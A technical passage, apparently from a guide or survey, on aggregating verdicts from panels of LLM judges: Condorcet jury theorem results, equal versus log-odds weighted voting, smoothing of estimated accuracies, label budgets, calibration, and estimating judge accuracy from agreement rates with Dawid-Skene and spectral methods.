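A judge who is 60% accurate has odds of 1.5 of being right, so the odds of two such judges multiply to 2.25, well below the strong judge's 9. In the panel with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, the weaker two have odds of 3 and 2.33, which multiply to 7 and exceed the best judge's 4. The same test gives the minimum accuracy that two equally good partners need for their combined odds to exceed those of a stronger judge.

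| Best judge is right | Each partner must be right more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55.1% |
| 70% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 81.3% |

### What survives of the theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem's claim that very large groups are almost always right holds up better with unequal judges than its claim that every enlargement helps. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) showed in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that, however unevenly ability is spread, the accuracy of a majority vote of independent judges approaches 1 as the group grows if their average accuracy is above one half, and 0 if it is below. At exactly one half, the limit can lie anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61.

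The average is less informative in a small panel. In one example from the same paper, one judge is always right and the other two are each right 28% of the time. Their average accuracy is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time. Conversely, two judges who are each right 72% of the time and one who is always wrong have an average accuracy of 48%, but their majority is right 52% of the time.

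A bigger panel is guaranteed to be better only under extra conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a less able newcomer lowers the group's average ability but makes it easier for the group to outvote individual errors. If each newcomer is worse than the last, accuracy can fall as the panel grows, in the extreme case towards one half.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *Are Two Better than One?*, give a condition that guarantees two newcomers will improve an odd-sized panel whose members are all better than chance. Like the test for three judges, it uses the product of the newcomers' odds. If that product exceeds the odds of the best existing member, the enlarged majority is more accurate. For example, two newcomers at 60% and 65% improve any odd-sized panel of judges at 70%, even though both are below its average. The condition is sufficient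 but not necessary for panels of three or more. In the running example, the third pair of weak judges doesn't meet the condition but still raises accuracy from 78.6% to 79.3%.

Their result also covers panels with two levels of ability. Adding one judge of each level always helps. For example, if a panel of one judge at 90% and two at 60% gains another of each, its majority is right 87.7% of the time, up from 79.2%. Grofman and colleagues used this panel to show that a majority can still do worse than its best member. Even when enlarging a panel improves it, the builder may be better off using one strong judge alone.

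All these results require most judges, or at least the average judge, to be better than chance, which the mathematics does not guarantee. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that if each voter's ability is drawn at random from a distribution that favours neither competence nor incompetence, the theorem's conclusion fails with probability 1. A builder who claims that using more judges improves accuracy therefore has to show that the judges are competent.

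### The case for equal votes

Equal votes are sometimes the best possible rule. In the panel with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, the log-odds weights that are optimal for independent judges give any two judges more combined weight than the third. The optimal weighted vote therefore always matches the majority verdict. Measuring the judges more precisely would not improve the panel's verdicts, and overestimating one judge could lower accuracy by giving that judge enough weight to overrule the other two.

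Measuring the judges' accuracy also takes many labelled items. If two judges with independent errors are right 80% and 75% of the time, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 1,100 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fewer labels, a builder may well pick the wrong judge as the best. The equal vote reaches 84.5% and doesn't require knowing which judge is more accurate.

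This advantage is largest when the builder knows almost nothing about the judges. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, simulated independent voters whose accuracies were spread evenly between just above 50% and just below 100%. A voter picked at random was right 75% of the time. The best member's average accuracy follows from the same distribution, and it is a harder baseline to beat:

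| Voters | Equal vote | Best member, if the builder knows which it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Someone who knows for certain which member of a panel of three or five is best should follow that member. For everyone else, an equal vote is much better than choosing a member at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related argument for including people whose competence is unknown: any substitute measure, such as a university degree, might mislead. A model's size or general reputation can mislead in the same way, as the results on TASTE suggest.

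Equal votes also prevent one model from deciding every verdict alone. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five voters whose accuracies are 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The optimal weights give the 90% voter more weight than the other four combined, so it decides every verdict. This is the right choice if the measured accuracies are correct and stay correct, because an equal vote is right only 82% of the time. But the panel then has every fault of that one model, including any preference for its own family's answers. A provider may also change a model after the builder has tested it. Suppose an update reduced the 80% judge in the panel of three to guessing. The majority would still be right 72.5% of the time, while that judge alone would be right only 50% of the time.

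A builder who uses equal votes doesn't have to rank the judges, but still needs some evidence that each one is better than chance. If two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, adding a third that guesses leaves the majority's accuracy at 80%, because the third judge only breaks ties at random. If the third judge is right 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 76.8%. Abramowitz and colleagues report that equal votes come close to the optimum when all the voters are better than chance, but are a poor approximation when some are worse than chance.

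### The Panel of LLM Evaluators

In 2024, when GPT-4 was the usual judge, Verga and colleagues tested it against three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They called the trio a Panel of LLM Evaluators, or PoLL.

In the main test, the judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and some worked examples. The panel combined the yes-or-no verdicts by "max voting", which appears to mean taking the verdict with the most votes. Human annotators graded the same answers without knowing which model had written them, and Verga and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the judges and the annotators.

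| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

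The gap between the panel and its own best member was much smaller. The panel led by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, but Haiku alone beat it by 0.006 on HotpotQA. Averaged over the three datasets, the panel scored 0.845 and Haiku 0.839. Most of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 therefore came from using small models that happened to suit the task. So did the savings, since Haiku alone costs less than a panel that includes it. But the best member varied by dataset, and the panel came first or second on all three without anyone having to choose a model.

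GPT-4 was also a weaker judge here than its reputation suggests. On Natural Questions, its kappa was 0.627, lower than the 0.651 of a program that just looked for the reference answer in the text. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa rose to 0.725, closing nearly three-quarters of the gap to the panel, which scored 0.763 with the standard prompt. The same instruction made almost no difference to Haiku and made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a fair comparison would need a prompt tuned for each judge.

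Combining the judges' verdicts seems to have helped more in another part of the study, where the judges scored chatbot replies and the panel averaged their scores. Verga and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of models with one based on votes from the public. The panel's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.778, compared with 0.676 to 0.730 for its members and 0.667 for GPT-4. On multi-step questions, the panel's errors in estimating the models' accuracy also varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Averaging can cancel opposing biases even when it barely improves the verdicts on individual answers.

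The results support only the conclusion that three small models of similar ability could replace a badly prompted GPT-4 on simple factual grading in 2024. Verga and colleagues left mathematics, reasoning and the choice of models for a panel to later work.

### When nearly equal judges gain almost nothing

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) partly addresses this with a larger test of 16 open models, each with up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the reference answer and decided whether another model's solution was correct. A program supplied the labels, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts.

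Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges, whose accuracies ranged from 88.24% to 89.55%. These are good conditions for an equal vote. The best panel consisted of Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time. It was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone.

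The best panel gets about 39 more verdicts right than Phi-4 out of 64,824, and it takes three times as many model calls. That gain is half the standard error of 0.12 points that Laddha and colleagues give for a single accuracy. The panel was also picked from ten after seeing the results, and only three of the ten beat Phi-4.

The three worst panels each contain both Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, two closely related models that can outvote any third judge when they agree. Their panel with Phi-4 scored 88.87%, 0.68 points below Phi-4 alone, even though each model's individual accuracy is within 1.4 points of Phi-4's. A majority can therefore lower a panel's accuracy by overruling its best judge, even when the judges differ little in ability, if the other judges tend to make the same mistakes.

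Laddha and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to shared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that fits this explanation, in which each judge is more likely to be wrong than right on some misleading items. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right on the other items but more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones. If 10% of items are misleading, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% rather than 100% as more judges vote.

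Faulty labels could produce the same ceiling. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, all five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7%. Five models that could see the reference answer would be unlikely to fail so often and at almost the same rate. If the program had misread some of the solutions, every judge that read them properly would lose the same marks, and no voting method could recover them. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program may misclassify a small fraction of answers, chiefly because of mathematical formatting. Separating the two explanations would require checking by hand a sample of the items where all the judges disagree with the label.

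## Weighting votes by measured competence

An equal vote lets two judges that are right 60% of the time overrule one that is right 90% of the time. A builder who has measured the judges' accuracy can give the more accurate ones more weight. If the judges make independent errors, Bayes' rule gives the best possible weights.

### Deriving the weights

Take a judge that is right with probability $p$ on good and bad outputs alike. It passes a good output with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $1-p$, so a pass is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely for a good output as for a bad one. For a judge at 90%, this ratio is 9. Under Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the output is good by the ratio, and a fail divides them by it. With several independent judges, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

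$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{votes})} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i v_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of good outputs, and $v_i$ is +1 if judge $i$ passes the output and −1 if the judge fails it. The panel should pass the output when the total is positive. This rule picks the more probable label for every possible set of votes, so no other way of combining the same votes can be right more often.

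Suppose half of the outputs are good. A judge with 90% accuracy passes one output, and two judges with 60% accuracy fail it. The odds that the output is good are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the weighted vote passes it, although an equal vote would fail it. If 90% of outputs were good, the prior log-odds would be 2.197, the same as the weight of the 90% judge's vote.

Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman found it counterintuitive that a judge's weight depends only on its own accuracy. The builder can therefore add or remove judges without recalculating the other weights.

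| Judge is right | Log-odds weight | Number that must all disagree with a 90% judge to overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 55% | 0.201 | 11 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 6 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.944 | 1 |

### What weak judges add to a strong one

With up to five 60% judges, the strong judge decides every verdict and the panel is right 90% of the time. The builder would be paying for votes that never change anything. A sixth weak judge makes it possible to overrule the strong one, but only when all six disagree with it. The panel of seven is then right with probability

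$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.4^6) + 0.1 \times 0.6^6 \approx 0.901$$

In 10,000 items, the six weak judges overrule the strong one correctly about 47 times and wrongly about 37 times. An equal vote of the same seven judges is right 79.3% of the time, so nearly all the benefit of the weights comes from making the strong judge harder to outvote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the weighted panel beats its best member if the other members' weights add up to more than the best member's.

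Adding weak judges improves accuracy. With 20 of them, the weighted panel is right 92.3% of the time and the equal vote 86.1%. The equal vote needs 32 weak judges to match the strong judge, and with that many the weighted panel is right 94.2% of the time. But a builder is unlikely to find 32 AI judges with independent errors.

Weak judges are more useful when there are two strong ones. In Shapley and Grofman's example, two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best judge alone is right 90.0% of the time, an equal vote 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong judges decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the other three decides.

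### Why raw accuracy makes a poor weight

Weighting each judge by its accuracy hardly differs from an equal vote. In the panel of three, the strong judge would get a weight of 0.9 and the two weak judges 1.2 between them, so the weak judges could still outvote it together, and the panel would still be right only 79.2% of the time. The same happens in any panel of three judges that are all better than chance, because two accuracies above 0.5 add up to more than 1 and no single accuracy can exceed 1.

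Log-odds weights also beat accuracy weights on real panels. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the verdicts of 38 judges on JudgeBench. An equal vote was right 70.4% of the time, a vote weighted by accuracy 70.7%, and a vote with log-odds weights 73.9%. On RewardBench, where most of the 104 judges were reward models (models trained to score outputs), the figures were 90.2%, 91.0% and 93.6%.

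### More than two options

When a judge chooses between $K$ options, its weight also depends on how it spreads its mistakes. Suppose it picks each wrong option equally often. It then gives any particular wrong verdict with probability $(1-p)/(K-1)$, and the ratio in Bayes' rule becomes

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

The panel adds up the weights of the judges who chose each option and picks the option with the largest total. A judge at chance, with $p = 1/K$, again gets zero weight.

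With five options, a judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 36, or 3.58, and one that is right 60% of the time gets ln 6, or 1.79. Two of the weaker judges who agree therefore exactly balance the stronger one, while with two options it would take more than five. Independent judges rarely pick the same wrong option when there are four, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

Ai and colleagues shuffle the options' labels for each question so that a judge's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. This suits multiple-choice answers but not grades from 1 to 5, because a judge that misses a 4 is more likely to give a 3 than a 1. For grades, the builder needs to know how often each judge gives each grade when each grade is correct, which takes many more labelled examples.

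### When "pass" and "fail" deserve different weights

A lenient judge's pass is weak evidence, but its fail may be strong evidence. With a sensitivity of Se and a specificity of Sp, the two verdicts contribute

$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{\text{Se}}{1-\text{Sp}}, \qquad \text{fail: } \ln\frac{1-\text{Se}}{\text{Sp}}$$

If a judge passes 95% of good outputs but fails only 45% of bad ones, its pass adds ln(0.95/0.55), or 0.55, and its fail subtracts ln(0.45/0.05), or 2.197, the same as a fail from the 90% judge. A single weight based on its 70% balanced accuracy would be 0.85 for both, which gives its passes too much weight and its fails too little. A pass from a judge that passes everything adds zero because it provides no information about the output.

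These separate weights can make a panel much more accurate than an equal vote would. If half of the outputs are good, a panel of seven such independent judges should fail any output that at least two of them fail. It then passes 95.6% of good outputs and fails 89.8% of bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 92.7%, compared with just under 70% for an equal vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* includes simulations of six independent judges with unequal sensitivities and specificities. In one setup, weights of this kind raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6%, even though the method learned them without reference labels.

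### Judges below chance

A judge that is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.405, so the formula reverses its vote, and the reversed vote is right 60% of the time. Whether to reverse it in practice depends on why the judge is wrong. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of a sensor so far out of calibration that it is reliably wrong, but they doubt that human reviewers are ever wrong so consistently. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, recommend ignoring sources that are wrong more often than right, because a malicious source that knows its vote is reversed can steer the verdict by voting correctly. An AI judge can cause the same problem without malice. If its provider fixes the fault and the judge becomes right 60% of the time, its reversed vote will be right only 40% of the time.

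The low score may also be due to chance. With 50 labels, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% scores below one half about 6% of the time, and reversing its votes would then make useful votes harmful. Dropping the judge is usually the better default and loses little information, since a judge with 40% accuracy gets a weight of only 0.405 even when its votes are reversed.

### How wrong the weights can be

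The true accuracies are unknown, and the log-odds formula magnifies errors in estimating them. With $n$ labels, the standard error of a weight is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 50 labels, the standard error of a judge's log-odds weight is about 0.29 for a 60% judge and 0.47 for a 90% judge. A 60% judge whose measured accuracy is within one standard error of the truth gets a weight between 0.12 and 0.70. The 90% judge would count as much as 18 of the 60% judges at the low end of that range and as much as three at the high end.

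These errors often have no effect, because the verdict depends only on which groups of judges can outvote the others. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, five voters have only seven distinct weighted majority rules, however finely the weights are set. In the panel of three, if the weak judges are measured correctly, the strong judge can still outvote both of them together unless its measured accuracy falls below 69%. Bai and colleagues compare accuracy to a staircase because it stays level as an estimate drifts from the truth, then drops suddenly when the error changes which group wins.

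Misjudging the weak judges' accuracy can lower the panel's accuracy by more than those judges could raise it. Suppose the builder overestimates all six weak judges in the panel of seven at 65%. Any five of them can then outvote the strong judge and the sixth, and the panel's accuracy falls from 90.1% to 88.6%. If the builder instead underestimates them at 55%, the strong judge decides every verdict, and accuracy falls only to 90.0%.

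This fits Bai and colleagues' advice, based on numerical examples, that underestimating a judge is safer than overestimating it. But the advice fails for the strong judge in the same panel. Underestimating it at 80% loses the same 1.5 points, while overestimating it at 95% loses only 0.1. In this panel, an error that narrows the gap between the strong judge and the rest does more harm than one that widens it.

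Small tests make such errors likely. With 20 labels, a judge that is 60% accurate scores 80% or more about one time in 20. If six such judges err independently, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 27%. A perfect score is worse, because it gives the judge an infinite weight, ln(1/0), and that judge then decides every verdict. A judge that is 90% accurate gets all 20 right about 12% of the time.

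### Smoothing and shrinkage

The usual remedy is to add some imaginary results to each judge's record. If a judge gets $k$ of $m$ items right, its smoothed weight is

$$\hat w = \ln\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which adds one right and one wrong answer, a perfect score on 20 items gives a weight of ln 21, or 3.04. Berend and Kontorovich (2015) prove in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* that these weights are the best possible if the judges are independent and their accuracies come from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without an assumption about how accuracies are distributed, no single rule is best for every panel.

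Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ pull the judges' estimated accuracies closer together, which makes their weights more equal. For example, $\alpha = 14$ and $\beta = 6$ add 20 imaginary items on which the judge was right 70% of the time. On a real test of 50 items, a score of 45 then gives a weight of 1.68 instead of 2.20, and a score of 30 gives 0.53 instead of 0.41. The strong judge counts as much as about three weak ones instead of more than five. As the number of imaginary items grows, the weights approach equality.

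Shrinkage protects against lucky scores but wastes information when the judges' abilities really differ. With the weights just given, five weak judges can overrule the strong judge and the sixth weak one, which again lowers the seven-judge panel's accuracy to 88.6%. The amount of shrinkage should therefore depend on how much the judges' true accuracies vary. The builder can estimate this variation from the judges' scores on similar tasks, or try several amounts of shrinkage and compare the results on labels not used to set the weights.

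Smoothing also helps the builder predict the panel's accuracy. Bai and colleagues proved a theorem which implies that if the judges are independent, and those rated at 70% are right 70% of the time (and likewise for other ratings), then the accuracy calculated for the panel is right on average. Scores smoothed with a suitable $\alpha$ and $\beta$ meet the condition on ratings, but raw test scores don't, because the highest ones are partly luck.

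Bai and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the accuracy a panel loses when its builder has only estimates of each judge's accuracy. For the panel rated at 80%, 75% and 70%, the loss is at most 4.3 points if each estimate is within five points of the true accuracy. That is nearly all of the 4.5 points by which this panel beats its best member, so the bound is too loose to show whether the panel is worth using.

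### How many labels the weights need

Berend and Kontorovich compared the log-odds weights with a cruder weight, $\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, a judge's measured distance from chance. The crude weight can't become infinite and is nearly proportional to the log-odds weight for judges close to chance, but it undervalues very good judges. In the running case, it gives the strong judge as much weight as four weak ones. If a coin toss breaks ties, the panel of seven is right 89.4% of the time.

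In their main simulation, Berend and Kontorovich gave five independent voters accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They were surprised that the unsmoothed log-odds weights needed about 60 labels per voter, on average, to overtake the crude ones. The smoothed weights beat both throughout, but had the advantage of being calculated using the true spread of accuracies. In a second simulation, with one nearly perfect voter and two near chance, the log-odds weights overtook the crude ones after only about 13 labels, so estimating weights becomes worthwhile sooner when the judges are more unequal.

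Formal guarantees require far more labels. Berend and Kontorovich's formula requires about 5,700 labels for a judge that is 90% accurate to ensure, with 95% confidence, that all the weights in a panel of seven are within 0.5 of their true values. A normal approximation gives a figure closer to 320. The formula is a poor guide to how many labels to buy because its guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

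Panel designers also have to divide their labels between fitting and checking. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes panel design as an accounting problem in which a stronger judge or a larger pool adds information but uses up some of those labels. A new judge can grade the same labelled items as the others, but it adds a weight to estimate and more possible panels to compare. With a fixed set of labels, this raises the chance of choosing a panel that scored well by luck.

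### Fitting the weights together

Instead of measuring each judge separately, the builder can fit all the weights at once by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a two-way outcome:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = b_0 + \sum_i b_i v_i$$

The software chooses the coefficients $b_i$ that make the reference labels most probable, given the judges' votes. If the judges are independent, the coefficients approach the log-odds weights as the number of labels grows. The constant $b_0$ accounts for both the share of good outputs and any difference in weight between a judge's pass and its fail. For the lenient judge above, $b_i$ would be 1.37, and the judge would lower $b_0$ by 0.83.

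Regression's main advantage is that it doesn't assume the judges are independent. If two judges always give the same verdict, separately measured weights count the evidence twice, while regression divides one judge's worth of weight between them. But regression needs more labels, because it estimates each judge's contribution given all the others. With few labels, it can give similar judges large weights of opposite sign to fit a handful of items. Separately measured weights stabilize with fewer labels, but at worse values if the judges share errors.

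A penalty on large weights reduces this problem and keeps the weights finite when some combination of votes predicts every label. An ordinary penalty pulls the weights towards zero. A builder who trusts an equal vote as a starting point can instead penalise differences between the weights, so that they become unequal only as far as the labels support.

### Different weights for different kinds of item

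Weights fitted on one kind of item can fail on another. The accuracies that Norman and colleagues measured for three judges give these weights:

| Judge | Weight from MT-Bench (preferences) | Weight from JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.73 | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.45 | 0.60 |

With weights fitted on MT-Bench, any two judges outvote the third, so the result is the same as an equal vote. With weights fitted on JudgeBench, Gemini outweighs the other two combined. A panel that used the MT-Bench weights, which are fitted on preferences, to check correctness would get about 86.4% of JudgeBench right, assuming independent errors, compared with 96.4% for Gemini alone.

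A judge's weight can even change sign from one kind of pair to another. Fable 5's results on TASTE would give it a weight of −0.80 on the 18 pairs whose proposals answer the same question and +0.80 on the other pairs. A weight based on its overall accuracy would be +0.41 for both kinds.

Refitting the weights for each of four kinds of item would split 200 labels into groups of only 50, with the errors described above. A reasonable compromise is to use a judge's overall record as the imaginary record in the smoothing formula, so that the judge's weight on one kind of item moves away from its overall weight only as evidence accumulates. Li's method includes an optional correction for features of the item, such as its topic, but as written this raises or lowers the panel's final probability without changing the judges' relative weights. Letting one judge count for more on code and another on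 essays requires a separate regression coefficient for each combination of judge and topic.

### Whether to keep the weak judges

In theory, adding a weak judge to a panel with the best possible weights cannot make its verdicts less accurate, because the builder can give that judge zero weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* tests whether this holds when the builder has to estimate everything from labels. Li compared panels of all available judges with panels of only the three, five or ten most accurate, on four benchmarks of paired responses. Over 100 random splits, Li fitted each panel on half of the items and tested it on the other half.

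The answer depends on the target. One target is accuracy. The other is a calibrated probability, meaning that among outputs to which the panel gives a 70% chance of being better, about 70% really are. Li scores the probabilities by their log loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the panel gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and a panel that always answered "50%" would score 0.693. These are the results on JudgeBench:

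| Panel | Right | Log loss before calibration | Log loss after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 judges, equal votes | 70.4% | 0.568 | 0.023 |
| All 38 judges, smoothed log-odds weights | 73.9% | 1.224 | 0.016 |
| Best 3 judges, same weights | 80.3% | 0.501 | 0.019 |
| Best 5 judges, same weights | 79.3% | 0.589 | 0.019 |

Discarding the weak judges raised accuracy by more than six points. Before calibration, the full weighted panel's probabilities were also worse than answering "50%" every time. Both results suggest that the judges were not independent. Weighting counts each repeated opinion as new evidence, so the panel becomes nearly certain of verdicts that are often wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a similar shortfall in majority voting, which was right 72.0% of the time when independent judges would be expected to reach about 94%.

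Li then fitted a three-parameter curve that converts the panel's raw probability into a corrected one. After this correction, the full panel had a lower log loss than the best three or best five judges on all four benchmarks. It also beat a panel with one judge from each of nine model families, by 0.0157 to 0.0185. Li argues that a weak judge's disagreement helps identify difficult items, on which the panel should be less confident. On LLMBar, however, the best ten judges did slightly better than all 53, two of which were below chance. Li advises builders to start with every judge, then remove those that are reliably below chance or whose verdicts the software often can't read.

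However, the calibrated losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. When a panel favours the wrong label, it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.693. An average loss of 0.016 therefore means the calibrated panel was wrong on at most 2.3% of the pairs, yet the same panel was wrong on 26.1% of them before calibration. A curve that only adjusts one number per pair could hardly remove so many errors unless nearly all the reference labels were the same and the curve learned to predict the common one. That would also explain why even the equal vote's loss fell to 0.023. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about the value of weak judges.

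Weak judges are therefore worth keeping, at most, for builders who need calibrated probabilities and have labels to fit them. For a single verdict per item, Li's own figures support using a small panel of the best judges. That panel scores 80.3% on JudgeBench, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4%, so replacing the judges with one newer model may improve accuracy more than any choice of weights.

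## Estimating competence without reference labels

Reference labels cost more than verdicts, but how often the judges agree with one another also gives some information about their accuracy. Two good judges agree often because both tend to find the correct verdict, while a judge that guesses agrees with each of the others about half the time. If the judges make independent mistakes, a builder can estimate their accuracies from these agreement rates without labelling any items, but if they share mistakes, the same calculation can rank the worst judges first.

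### Three judges and three agreement rates

Code a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, and multiply two judges' verdicts on the same item. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Suppose that half of the outputs are good, that each judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, and that the judges are conditionally independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the average product is

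$$m_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) - p_1(1-p_2) - (1-p_1)p_2 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The quantity $2p-1$ is the judge's skill, and here it equals Youden's J. Two judges give one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. A third judge brings the number of pairs to three, and the three equations give three accuracies:

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

Take judges that are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, with skills of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The builder doesn't know these figures and sees only how often the judges agree:

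| Pair of judges | Agree on | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 66% of items | 0.32 |
| 90% and 60% | 58% of items | 0.16 |
| 70% and 60% | 54% of items | 0.08 |

For the first judge, 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 is 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 70% and 60% for the other two judges.

The square root can also be negative, since judges that are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three. The builder therefore has to assume that most of the judges beat chance. A single judge below chance can then be identified because its products with the others are negative. The assumption can fail on particular kinds of item. Most models did worse than chance on the TASTE pairs whose proposals answered the same question, and a method based on agreement would have rated the few exceptions as the bad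 judges.

The estimates also need many items, particularly when the judges are weak. The formula for the 90% judge divides by 0.08, so a small error in that number changes the result a great deal. It takes about 6,400 unlabelled items to measure that judge as precisely as 100 labelled ones would. With three judges at 80%, about 230 unlabelled items are enough for the same precision.

Two judges that pass nearly everything will agree on most items even if neither has any skill, so the builder should measure agreement by the covariance, which is the average product of the two judges' verdicts minus the product of their average verdicts. If a share $\pi$ of outputs is good, the covariance equals $4\pi(1-\pi)J_1J_2$. Pairwise covariances therefore give the judges' relative skill, but the absolute level depends on $\pi$. If 90% of outputs are good and the builder assumes that half are, every estimated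 $J$ will be 60% of its true value. A small labelled sample can supply $\pi$.

### Dawid and Skene's method

The best-known way of estimating accuracy from agreement dates from 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for people who classify the same cases. It estimates the labels and the judges' error rates together:

1. Guess a label for every item, usually the majority verdict.
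2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity. With more than two labels, calculate how often the judge gives each verdict for each label.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to the judges' verdicts, using these rates, to find the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an item with a probability of 0.8 as four-fifths good and one-fifth bad, until the rates stop changing.

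Suppose a builder runs this on the three judges above with an unlimited supply of items. The first pass estimates their accuracies at 85%, 81% and 73%. The two weaker judges look much better than they are because each one's vote helped to form the majority. After five passes the estimates are 82%, 75% and 62%. The weaker judges together can still just outvote the strong one, so a builder who stops here will get the same verdicts as a majority vote. More passes move the estimates slowly towards 90%, 70% and 60%. The strong judge then outweighs the other two, and the panel's accuracy rises from 83.4% to 90%.

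The result can also depend on the first guess, since the method may settle on a solution that no small change improves. A spectral method, which Parisi and colleagues published in 2014, avoids the repeated guessing. It puts the covariances between judges' verdicts in a matrix. Like the earlier method, it assumes that the verdicts are independent given the correct answer. Each off-diagonal entry is then proportional to the product of two judges' skills, and the leading eigenvector gives the judges' relative skills.

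### When the judges agree because they make the same mistakes

Now pair the 90% judge with two identical copies of the 60% judge. The strong judge's average product with each copy is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the copies' product with each other is 1. The formula gives

$$\text{strong judge: } \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{1}} = 0.16, \qquad \text{each copy: } \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 1}{0.16}} = 1$$

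The estimated accuracies are therefore 58% for the strong judge and 100% for the copies. A panel weighted using these estimates would follow the copies on every item and be right 60% of the time. An equal vote would be no more accurate, but it wouldn't produce an estimate that the panel is 100% accurate.

Much weaker dependence is enough to distort the formula's estimates. Two independent judges with 60% accuracy agree on 52% of items. If shared mistakes raise the two weak judges' agreement to 58%, the formula estimates that all three judges are 70% accurate, and the strong judge no longer appears better. This happens if the weak judges are wrong together on only 19% of items, instead of the 16% expected by chance.

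Three judges are too few to detect this dependence, because three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution. A fourth judge allows a check, since $m_{12}m_{34}$ and $m_{13}m_{24}$ should be equal if all four are independent. If judges 1 and 2 are 90% and 70% accurate and judges 3 and 4 are the two copies, $m_{12}m_{34}$ is 0.32 and $m_{13}m_{24}$ is 0.013.

Judges can also be dependent without resembling each other, because some items are harder than others. Ai and colleagues give an example in which every judge guesses on 30% of questions and is always right on the rest. Each judge is right 85% of the time, but the average product for any pair is 0.7, which the formula would convert to an accuracy of 92%. In this case the error is the same for every judge, so the relative weights remain correct and only the panel's confidence is too high.

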